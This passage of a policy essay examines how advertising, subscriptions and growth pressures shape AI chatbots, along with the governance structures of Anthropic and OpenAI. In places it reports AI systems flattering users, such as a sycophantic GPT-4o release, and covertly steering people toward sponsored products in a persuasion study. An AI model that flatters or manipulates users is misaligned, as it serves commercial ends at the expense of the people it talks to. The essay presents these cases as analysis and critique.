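OpenAI's main reply is that advertising pays for free access, as Friar argued at Davos. Advertising currently covers very little of that cost. A dollar per user per year is about 8 cents a month, while OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter alone was $10.9 billion. Investors and paying customers must be covering most of the cost of free users. The argument would be stronger at $50 per user, when advertising could fund a much better free product than many people could afford themselves. But keeping its principles would also cost OpenAI the most revenue at that level.

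The company also describes advertising as one part of a diversified business, alongside subscriptions, business contracts and usage fees. This is a strong reply today, because OpenAI could drop ads if they harmed users. Its total revenue over nine days is about equal to a year of ad revenue. The reply will weaken if advertising grows faster than the company's other revenue, and it has never applied to everyone inside the company. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March OpenAI hired David Dugan, a former Meta vice-president, to run its advertising sales. His team presumably has to deliver advertising revenue, whatever share of the total that is.

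Finally, OpenAI points to its measures of trust. In March, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. In August, it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", which is a weaker claim because a score can fall and still be strong. It gave no figures either time. The results suggest that labelled ads below the answers haven't annoyed many people, but they are poor evidence about manipulation, because people can trust something that serves them badly. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the flattering chatbot more than the critical one.

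### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promised to keep Claude free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placement. Its main argument was that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. People could still buy things through Claude, but on their own initiative and not an advertiser's.

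Anthropic's promise not to run ads costs it less than the same promise would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Altman replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people. The remark is unkind, but paying customers do fund the ad-free product. Anthropic could also reverse its promise, since it said only that it would be open about its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Its spending commitments could one day give it a reason to do so.

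In December 2025, Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, began using people's conversations with its Meta AI chatbot to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks the chatbot about hiking may later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects such as religion, health or politics for this. It left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first, but people who used Meta AI elsewhere couldn't opt out.

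A company like Meta could run a chatbot without ads and still profit by using what people tell it to target ads elsewhere. A promise to keep ads out of the answers, or even out of the app, therefore doesn't rule out using conversations for advertising. OpenAI has promised to keep ads out of the answers but not to keep conversations out of advertising, although its users can turn personalisation off.

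### When the answer does the selling

OpenAI's promise to keep advertising out of its answers is valuable because people are bad at noticing ads in a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang et al., 2024), 179 people used a chatbot that either had no ads, wove unlabelled ads into its answers, or labelled its ads. People struggled to spot the ads and rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

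In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and colleagues (2026) measured how well a chatbot could steer people towards sponsored products. About 2,000 people picked a book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly made a fifth of the titles "sponsored". Of those who used a search engine that gave the sponsored titles better positions, 22% chose one, barely above chance, compared with 61% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them. Most of the chatbot users didn't notice the steering, and labelling the books as sponsored didn't significantly reduce its effect.

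Neither experiment tested ads like ChatGPT's, which appear in a box below the answer. The result about labels is more relevant to Sponsored Agents, where users talk to the advertiser's agent. But someone who has clicked on a company's ad knows they are talking to that company's agent, while the people choosing books had no reason to expect a sales pitch.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports Farmer and Harding's (2026) finding that explicit signs of a profit motive can lower what people will pay for a product that an AI recommends. A company could respond by keeping its recommendations neutral or by making the motive harder to see.

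Tannenbaum's own study, dated 21 November, looked at how ChatGPT's models respond to people who want to buy something. Of the first replies to 279 requests made to GPT models from 2023 to 2025, 23% contained a recommendation such as "best option" and 39% contained a qualification such as "it depends". None contained a phrase that moved the sale forward, such as "add to cart". In 2026, GPT-5.4 used such phrases in 9.5% of answers to prompts that mentioned buying or booking, and almost never in answers to other shopping questions.

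By default, the models behave more like advisers than sellers, but different instructions can change this. Tannenbaum gave a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, five invented shopping scenarios, telling it to act once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. It proposed a concrete next step in all five scenarios as a sales representative, but in only two as an assistant. In both roles, it clearly picked the right product in three of the five.

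Five scenarios are far too few to estimate how large the effect is. The phrase counts also miss sales language that uses different wording, and the study doesn't compare accounts with and without ads, so it can't show whether advertising has changed ChatGPT. Tannenbaum, who works for Aiso, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, argues in the paper for specialised sales agents. The counts are still a useful baseline, because repeating them every six months on free accounts could show whether phrases such as "add to cart" begin to appear in answers to questions about wardrobes.

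### Subscriptions and usage fees

Removing ads wouldn't end the conflict. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o nine months before it announced any advertising, and declared its Code Orange three months before that announcement. Advertising can, however, make the harm harder for users to notice. Usage fees can reward a company for wasting tokens, but the customer is billed for those tokens. Someone who buys a mattress they didn't need after a conversation with a chatbot pays the mattress shop, and may never connect the purchase to the conversation.

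Advertising also gives people a reason to subscribe. OpenAI sells its Plus plan partly as a way to avoid ads, so it gains something if the ads irritate people enough that they pay.

For now, subscriptions probably give OpenAI a stronger reason than advertising to make free users form a habit. A year of Go costs $96, so a free user with a 2% chance of subscribing for a year is worth $1.92 in expected subscription revenue, compared with about $1 from ads. If ads brought in $50 per user, as the 2030 target might require, the chance of subscribing would have to be above 52% for expected subscription revenue to exceed ad revenue.

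## How do AI companies describe the trade-off in public?

OpenAI has told users that the trade-off hardly exists. In its August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, the company wrote that its goals were "aligned with yours", because people ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing. AI companies have also argued that growth spreads the benefits of AI and pays for safety research, that users can decide for themselves, and that a company that slowed down alone would only fall behind.

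These arguments may be sincere, but a company that cared only about growth could make them too. Actions that sacrifice growth are better evidence, because an insincere company is less likely to take them. Suppose half of all companies are sincere about protecting their users. If every company publishes the same promise, reading it leaves the chance that a given company is sincere at 50%. If 60% of the sincere companies and 10% of the others would withdraw a popular feature that was bad for people, seeing a company do so raises that chance to 86%.

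### Statements of purpose

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could hinder broad benefit. It had therefore seen the problem more than four years before it released ChatGPT. In April 2026, Altman published new principles, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as more conciliatory, more political and more concerned with the present than the Charter.

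Anthropic's 2021 incorporation papers gave its purpose as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Later versions changed the stated aim to the long-term benefit of humanity.

| Company | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work, benefits all of humanity |
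| Anthropic | Develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity |
| Google | Organise the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful |
| Meta | Bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone |
| xAI | Understand the universe |

A purpose this broad doesn't protect individual users. A company that expects its models to cure cancer could conclude that humanity benefits when people chat for another ten minutes a day, as long as their subscriptions pay for the research.

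Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document it uses to train the model's values, is much more specific. The January 2026 version says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person is, so that people return because they benefit and not because they feel compelled to. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, but it should help someone who depends on it for emotional support find other support as well. This standard is very close to long-term interest as defined earlier. Anthropic also wrote that it must be willing to give up commercial success whenever its mission requires it, "despite serious incentives to the contrary".

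Anthropic's constitution for Claude deserves more weight than a press release because Anthropic trains Claude on it. A company that wanted people to become dependent on its chatbot would be foolish to train the chatbot to avoid encouraging dependence. But the constitution guides Claude's answers, while Anthropic's managers decide which version of Claude to release. If Anthropic published how heavy users' reliance changes with each new model, the data would show whether those decisions also avoid encouraging dependence.

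### Growth spreads the benefits

OpenAI made its case for growth on 8 June 2026, when it announced that it had filed to go public. In *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's CEO and chief scientist compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where electric light lengthened the day and pumps and refrigerators took over some of the hardest chores. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) summarises the conclusion as a call to distribute AI broadly instead of leaving a handful of companies or governments in control.

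This is a good argument for giving more people access, but a much weaker one for getting each person to use AI more. If a chatbot has 100 million users who each spend ten minutes a day on it, the company can raise total use by half by finding 50 million more users or by getting the existing ones to stay for fifteen minutes. Only finding new users spreads the benefits to more people. OpenAI could have met its "Code Orange" target for daily active users either by attracting new users or by persuading weekly users to come every day.

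The history of rural electricity also complicates this argument, because growth alone didn't bring electricity to everyone. In the early 1930s, only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private power companies didn't build lines that wouldn't pay for themselves. Cooperatives later connected most of the rest with federal loans. OpenAI may not need that kind of help, since extending a chatbot to another household costs far less than extending a power line.

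OpenAI spends heavily on people who pay nothing, which counts in its favour, although these users may later subscribe and are also the audience for its ads. Zhao Ying (赵颖) notes in *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI's plan lists affordability, privacy, safety and public oversight as essential but doesn't say how to balance them against commercial interests. One way would be to judge the free product by what people get done with it, and to count it as a success when someone needs ChatGPT less than they did a year ago.

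### Commercial success pays for safety

Anthropic argues that a successful company can do more for safety than a struggling one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains how in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, people take jobs there because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to explain their decision to the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

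Amodei acknowledges that the race works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Similarly, if a company puts a tenth of each additional dollar into safety and the rest into stronger models, growth increases both the safety budget and the danger that budget is supposed to reduce. The argument that growth funds safety also sets no limit on growth, because another billion dollars could always pay for more safety research.

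For ordinary users, the main weakness of the Race to the Top is that recruits can respond only to practices they can see. An engineer might turn down a company because its safety reports lack detail, but wouldn't know that the company had tested a more candid chatbot, found that people returned to it less often, and dropped it. The Race to the Top will therefore probably improve what companies publish more than how they choose between versions of a chatbot.

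Anthropic has sometimes kept to its principles when doing so hurt its business, so they are probably not only marketing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause significant reputational harm however the courts rule.

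That sacrifice protected people from surveillance and weapons, but it did little for someone who talks to Claude too much. The closest equivalent for users is Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". A list of those occasions with estimated costs would let outsiders see how many concerned users.

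Critics doubt that Anthropic's priorities match its language. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and telling investors that the total market for its products could exceed $30 trillion. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines Anthropic's own reasoning in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you think you would do it more safely than your rivals, but he argues that anyone who does so has a greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

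Soares also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared around the time of Anthropic's share sale. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges. The signatories range from the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart to Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to develop faster. Some, including a co-founder of xAI, have built competing products. Such a varied group is unlikely to share a single motive, but the statement consists of two accusing sentences and a verdict, and it gives no evidence for any of them.

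### Trust makes everyone's interests the same

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

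OpenAI was reassuring users with a measure that had misled the company four months earlier, when, according to four employees, the flattering version of GPT-4o did well on it.

Google has long had a slogan for the same idea, "Focus on the user and all else will follow." Its founders told investors in the 2004 prospectus for its share sale that serving users was their first priority. The idea was quite plausible for a search engine, because someone who searches for a train timetable and gets a shoe shop notices at once and can try another search engine. Users' trust is a less reliable guide to whether a product serves them when they can't check the advice it gives.

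Meta's statements show how easily a company can treat use of its products as proof that they benefit people. On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter promising people a superintelligence that would help them become who they aspire to be. On the same day, he told investors that better recommendations had led people to spend 5% more time on Facebook and 6% more on Instagram. The two messages don't contradict each other, but the increases don't show that people aspired to spend more time on either app.

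Elon Musk, who founded xAI, says his social network, X, should maximise "unregretted user-seconds", meaning time that people don't later wish they had spent differently. This is a better measure than most. In January 2025, he wrote that X was promoting too much negativity, which increased total time but not unregretted time. No one can tell whether this changed what people see until X publishes how it measures regret. In July 2025, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion with an affection score that rises as people talk to it. If xAI had applied Musk's measure to Ani, it would have asked users a few months later whether they regretted the time.

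A company that believes in the importance of trust could prove it by reporting cases where what earned users' trust did not benefit them, and then choosing what did benefit them. OpenAI partly did this when it made GPT-5 less flattering, though it declared the Code Orange soon afterward.

### Users should choose for themselves

Zuckerberg made the most general version of this argument in an April 2025 podcast. Asked about AI friends, he said that when someone finds a thing valuable and an outsider thinks it is bad for them, the person is usually right and the outsider hasn't yet understood why. Zhao reports that OpenAI, in its June 2026 plan, similarly promises everyone a personal AGI they can benefit from in the way they choose.

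Companies don't always agree on what it means to respect a user's choice. OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than give an answer. That leaves the decision with the user, but it also overrides the wishes of a user who has already thought about it for a month and wants an opinion.

A company's commitment to choice is most convincing when it allows choices that go against its own interests. OpenAI retired GPT-4o over the objections of paying customers who had chosen it, four months before promising people AI on their own terms. Meta gave most users of its chatbot no way to stop the company from using their conversations for advertising. Both companies may have had good reasons, since old models cost money to run and free products need income. But they seem to invoke people's right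 to choose more readily when adding a feature than when someone wants to keep an old one or opt out of a new one.

A company could easily go further. It could let people move their stored memory to a rival's chatbot in one click. It could also ask every new user in the first week whether they want the chatbot to end replies with questions and send unprompted messages, and publish how many said no. Usage would fall somewhat, and the size of the drop would show how much of the earlier use people had chosen.

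### No company can slow down alone

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The promise is unusual, and keeping it would require OpenAI to sacrifice a great deal, but OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies.

Since then, AI executives have more often argued that everyone has to slow down together. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and incorporated xAI the same month. Altman and Pachocki's plan calls for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary, according to Zhao. The September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits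 to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step unilaterally. Amodei argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Coordinating a slowdown is difficult. If one company waits a year and its rivals don't, its customers switch to them and the dangerous models arrive anyway. Competition law can make it risky for companies to agree on a pace. But the difficulty of coordinating is also a convenient argument, because it lets a company support a slowdown without starting one. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow frontier development on its own.

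A month later, Anthropic did so to a small extent. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files that contain the trained model. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing and running models to safety projects. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety.

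The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the progress happens anyway.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Amodei suggests that a law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

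| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research (Lifland); 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research (Lifland) |

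Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's. They explain that waiting achieves so little because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would add nearly that much time.

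A delay can be expensive for a company even if it does little for safety. Business customers in this market move their spending within a few months, so six weeks is a long time, and the 100 staff could have been working on the next product. But the delay didn't affect any model that customers were already using, and Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already collected the money from its share sale. The delay was moderately costly, and it shows that a company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals.

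Lifland thinks companies should go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious about a deal. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

These arguments have little to do with flattery or dependence, where the case for waiting is weaker. A company can remove a manipulative goodbye message without an international agreement, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors without waiting for its competitors. The case for waiting is stronger when a company considers making its chatbot franker by default, because it could lose users to flattering rivals in the first few months. A company worried about this could publicly promise to switch as soon as two named competitors do. It would risk nothing unless they agreed, and the promise would show whether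 competition was really the obstacle.

### What Anthropic tells different audiences

A company can be punished for misleading its investors, so a prospectus is a useful check on what it tells everyone else. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance buyers' financial interests against its public purpose and the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, which acknowledges that mission and profit may diverge. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had said this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less, but the price rose 17% on the first day.

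The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing hardly mention users' well-being, judging by reviewers' accounts. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found that they take up about 30% of the filing and cover catastrophe, job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and doesn't mention deskilling. Yet Anthropic's own researchers had found that programmers learned less when they used an AI assistant.

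Chakravorti attributes the gap to the purpose of a prospectus, which is to tell investors about harms that could cost the company money, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. A programmer who slowly loses a skill and never connects this to Claude costs the shareholders nothing, so even a completely honest list of risks to investors could leave that programmer out. Chakravorti runs a register of AI's harms and proposes a second document for risks to the public, so he has some stake in finding the prospectus inadequate.

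Anthropic's statements about self-improving AI differ more sharply between audiences.

| Audience | Anthropic's message |
|---|---|
| Readers of Claude's constitution | The company must be willing to give up commercial success for its mission |
| Investors | The core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the business will lose to rivals if this fails (in Mowshowitz's summary) |
| Lawmakers and the public | A waiting period should limit how fast AI improves AI, and no company should let models build their successors without people involved |

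Anthropic could believe all three. If a law made every company observe the same waiting period, none would lose its place, and Anthropic could continue the plan it described to investors at a slower pace. But no such law exists yet, and Anthropic has told investors that it needs to move fast in the area where it considers speed most dangerous. Its tone also varies. Soares reports that Amodei changed the subject in September when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he believed AI could kill everyone. In October, Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern.

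Anthropic's requests to lawmakers are also less clear-cut than Amodei's essays. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with bold stands at substantial cost, but concludes that a leaked bill the company had drafted was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

OpenAI's messages are harder to compare because its draft prospectus is still confidential. Altman said in a podcast that he was "0%" excited about running a public company and that it might be "really annoying" for OpenAI to be one (Rogelberg, 2026). In August 2025, OpenAI told users that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful. The following year, its finance chief wrote that the company's economics get stronger as use becomes a habit. OpenAI will have to explain to investors in its prospectus why people return, and users will be able to read that explanation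 too.

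## Can a company's own structure hold back commercial pressure?

A company can build restraint into its legal structure, so that users depend less on what its executives promise in public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this. Their structures let managers give up revenue to protect users but rarely require them to, and the people who could overrule the managers may not hear about a harmful product until long after its release.

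### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day is surely affected by it, so directors have to consider users. But the law doesn't set how much weight users get, so directors could presumably give 80% to profit. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter describe two other splits in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026): equal weight for all three interests, or 20% for profit and 40% for each of the other two.

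A court is unlikely to correct the balance that directors choose. Their decision satisfies the duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the outcome, and choose something that at least one person of sound judgement would approve. Suppose a board must choose between a frank chatbot and a flattering one that earns more. Either choice would probably survive a lawsuit, because the board could justify the frank one as better for users and the flattering one as a source of revenue for research that benefits humanity.

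A public benefit corporation's legal form gives its directors more freedom to sacrifice profit for the public's sake. They can do so openly, on a large scale and for years, while directors of an ordinary company can get away with only small or occasional sacrifices.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company such as OpenAI, they need at least 2% of the shares, which would cost about $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In a listed company such as Anthropic, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so going public has made the duty much easier to enforce. Few investors will want to sue, though, because OpenAI's directors wouldn't owe damages unless they had a conflict of interest, and a shareholder has little reason to challenge a release that made their shares more valuable.

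Users can't sue under this duty because, under Delaware's statute, being affected by the company's conduct doesn't by itself mean they are owed a duty. They would need a different law, such as one creating a duty of loyalty owed directly to them.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of shares that divide control of the company. The public holds Class A, with one vote per share. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Employees other than the founders have Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class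 N shares, which normally have no votes.

| Matter | Who decides | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Which model to release | Executives | The board |
| Four of the seven directors | The trust | For one of the four, the board's nominating committee and the employees |
| The other three directors | The founders | Nobody, while most founders agree |
| General shareholder votes | The founders | Nobody, while most founders agree |
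| Who serves as a trustee | The existing trustees | Before the listing, a large majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms |

If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

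The trust's board majority depends on a seat it does not fully control. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the rule for this seat, one of the trust's four. If the trust appoints the director, or dismisses them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote. The trust can therefore count on only three seats, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

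In October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force.

Shareholders may also be able to change or abolish the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority could do so without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed how large. The pre-listing charter doesn't contain this power, so loops thinks it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published either. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If the power survived the listing and depends on votes, outside investors can no longer use it without the founders.

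The founders' votes protect the company from impatient shareholders. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Investors who run out of patience can sell their shares but can't replace the founders. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale and a private sale held alongside it. With that money, the company also doesn't need to please new investors soon.

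But suppliers can have influence without votes, because a company that needs their money and computing power has to listen to them. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and may provide another $10 billion in financing if certain conditions are met.

Protection from shareholders also leaves a company only as careful as the people who control it. Mark Zuckerberg has controlled a majority of Meta's votes for years, so investors could not have dismissed him for making its chatbots more cautious, but he reportedly found the cautious ones boring.

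### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's structure gives more power to a single body, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can veto changes to the company's public purpose and certain major transactions. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and staff 47%. Holders of two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes can remove up to a third of the directors in any year, but the Foundation picks the replacements.

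The Foundation has these powers largely because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on them. In December 2024, OpenAI planned to turn its non-profit into a large shareholder without control. It dropped that plan the following May after talks with the two offices. Fried and Reiter list the conditions on which the attorneys general then agreed not to object to the restructuring, including these:

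- A majority of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
- On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and ignore profit.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company.

The committee's veto is the most useful formal power in either structure for protecting users, because it can block an individual release. Anthropic's trust would have to act through the directors it appoints.

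The weakness is that the Foundation was mostly supervising itself. In April 2026, all but one of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, and could also intervene if the Foundation neglected its mission. But Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, means or political clout to do this effectively.

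### A popular release that harms some users

Suppose a new version of a chatbot makes people more likely to return each week, but leaves 0.5% of them more isolated. Staff would soon notice the rise in retention, but they would learn about the isolation only if they had tested for it, and the directors would learn about it only if a manager told them. OpenAI's board found out about ChatGPT's release after it happened, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter cite.

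Anthropic's trustees are even further from such decisions. They receive five days' notice of certain major transactions, which don't include routine model updates. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the release | Executives or the board | Executives, the board or the Safety and Security Committee |
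| Who could replace directors who allowed it | The trust for most seats, the founders for the rest | The Foundation |
| Who could sue or intervene over the directors' duties | Shareholders | Shareholders and, through the Foundation, the attorneys general |

OpenAI's committee could intervene only if making some people more isolated counts as a safety issue. It probably could count, because the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include everything the committee decides. But the committee seems to have had similar powers in April 2025, when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the committee considered that release.

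Anthropic's trustees could replace directors who had approved the release, but by then people would have been using the new version for months. The trustees also may not see intervening as their job. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a structure meant for "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company, and releasing a chatbot that is slightly too hard to stop using doesn't sound much like one.

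Stopping the release would also cost money. If withdrawing the new version reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the OpenAI Foundation, with its 26% stake, would lose $2.6 billion that it could have given to good causes. At Anthropic's listing price, the same drop would cost each founder about $130 million on paper, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The company's own Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5% of the shares, would lose $500 million. Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing, which makes them the most disinterested people in either structure, but they are also among the least likely to hear about the problem in time.

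### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board tested its power by dismissing Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. At the time, the non-profit's directors fully controlled the business and had no duty to protect investors' money. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit arm, got a few minutes' notice.

Fried and Reiter report that Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, then resigned in protest, and that Microsoft offered him, Altman and their colleagues jobs. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company die, one replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. On 22 November, the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and every director but one had to step down.

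The crisis is poor evidence of how a board would deal with a harmful product, because people still disagree about why the directors acted. Fried and Reiter think safety concerns were at least part of the reason. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review found a breakdown in trust.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman is evidence of the limits of legal power. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders". In Fried and Reiter's summary, these employees will care more about profit than about the social mission. Anthropic has now given its employees a formal vote that they could use against the trust. They might equally use it to support the trust, since Anthropic says that many people work there because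 of its safety practices.

OpenAI's committee may find its veto easier to use, because delaying a model update would anger far fewer people than dismissing a popular chief executive. Even so, two of the directors who lost their seats, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued in the *Economist* in 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves.

### Can mission guardians do more harm than good?

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. Critics usually say these guardians do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff's goodwill. Weiss (2026) adds that mission-minded outsiders often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to founders and investors.

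Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. They answer to nobody, and a mission as open-ended as benefiting humanity gives no clear measure for rewarding them. Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble", because guardians may both harm investors and defeat their own purpose.

Its first example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it left responsibility for protecting the brand's social mission to a group of directors who chose their own successors. This worked quietly for two decades. In 2021, the directors decided, over Unilever's objections, to stop licensing the brand to its Israeli distributor. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, though the boycott may not explain the whole fall. In 2022, Unilever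 overrode the directors by giving the distributor the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel.

The second example is OpenAI in 2023. Altman stayed, and researchers with a reputation for caution, such as Ilya Sutskever, later left to found rival companies.
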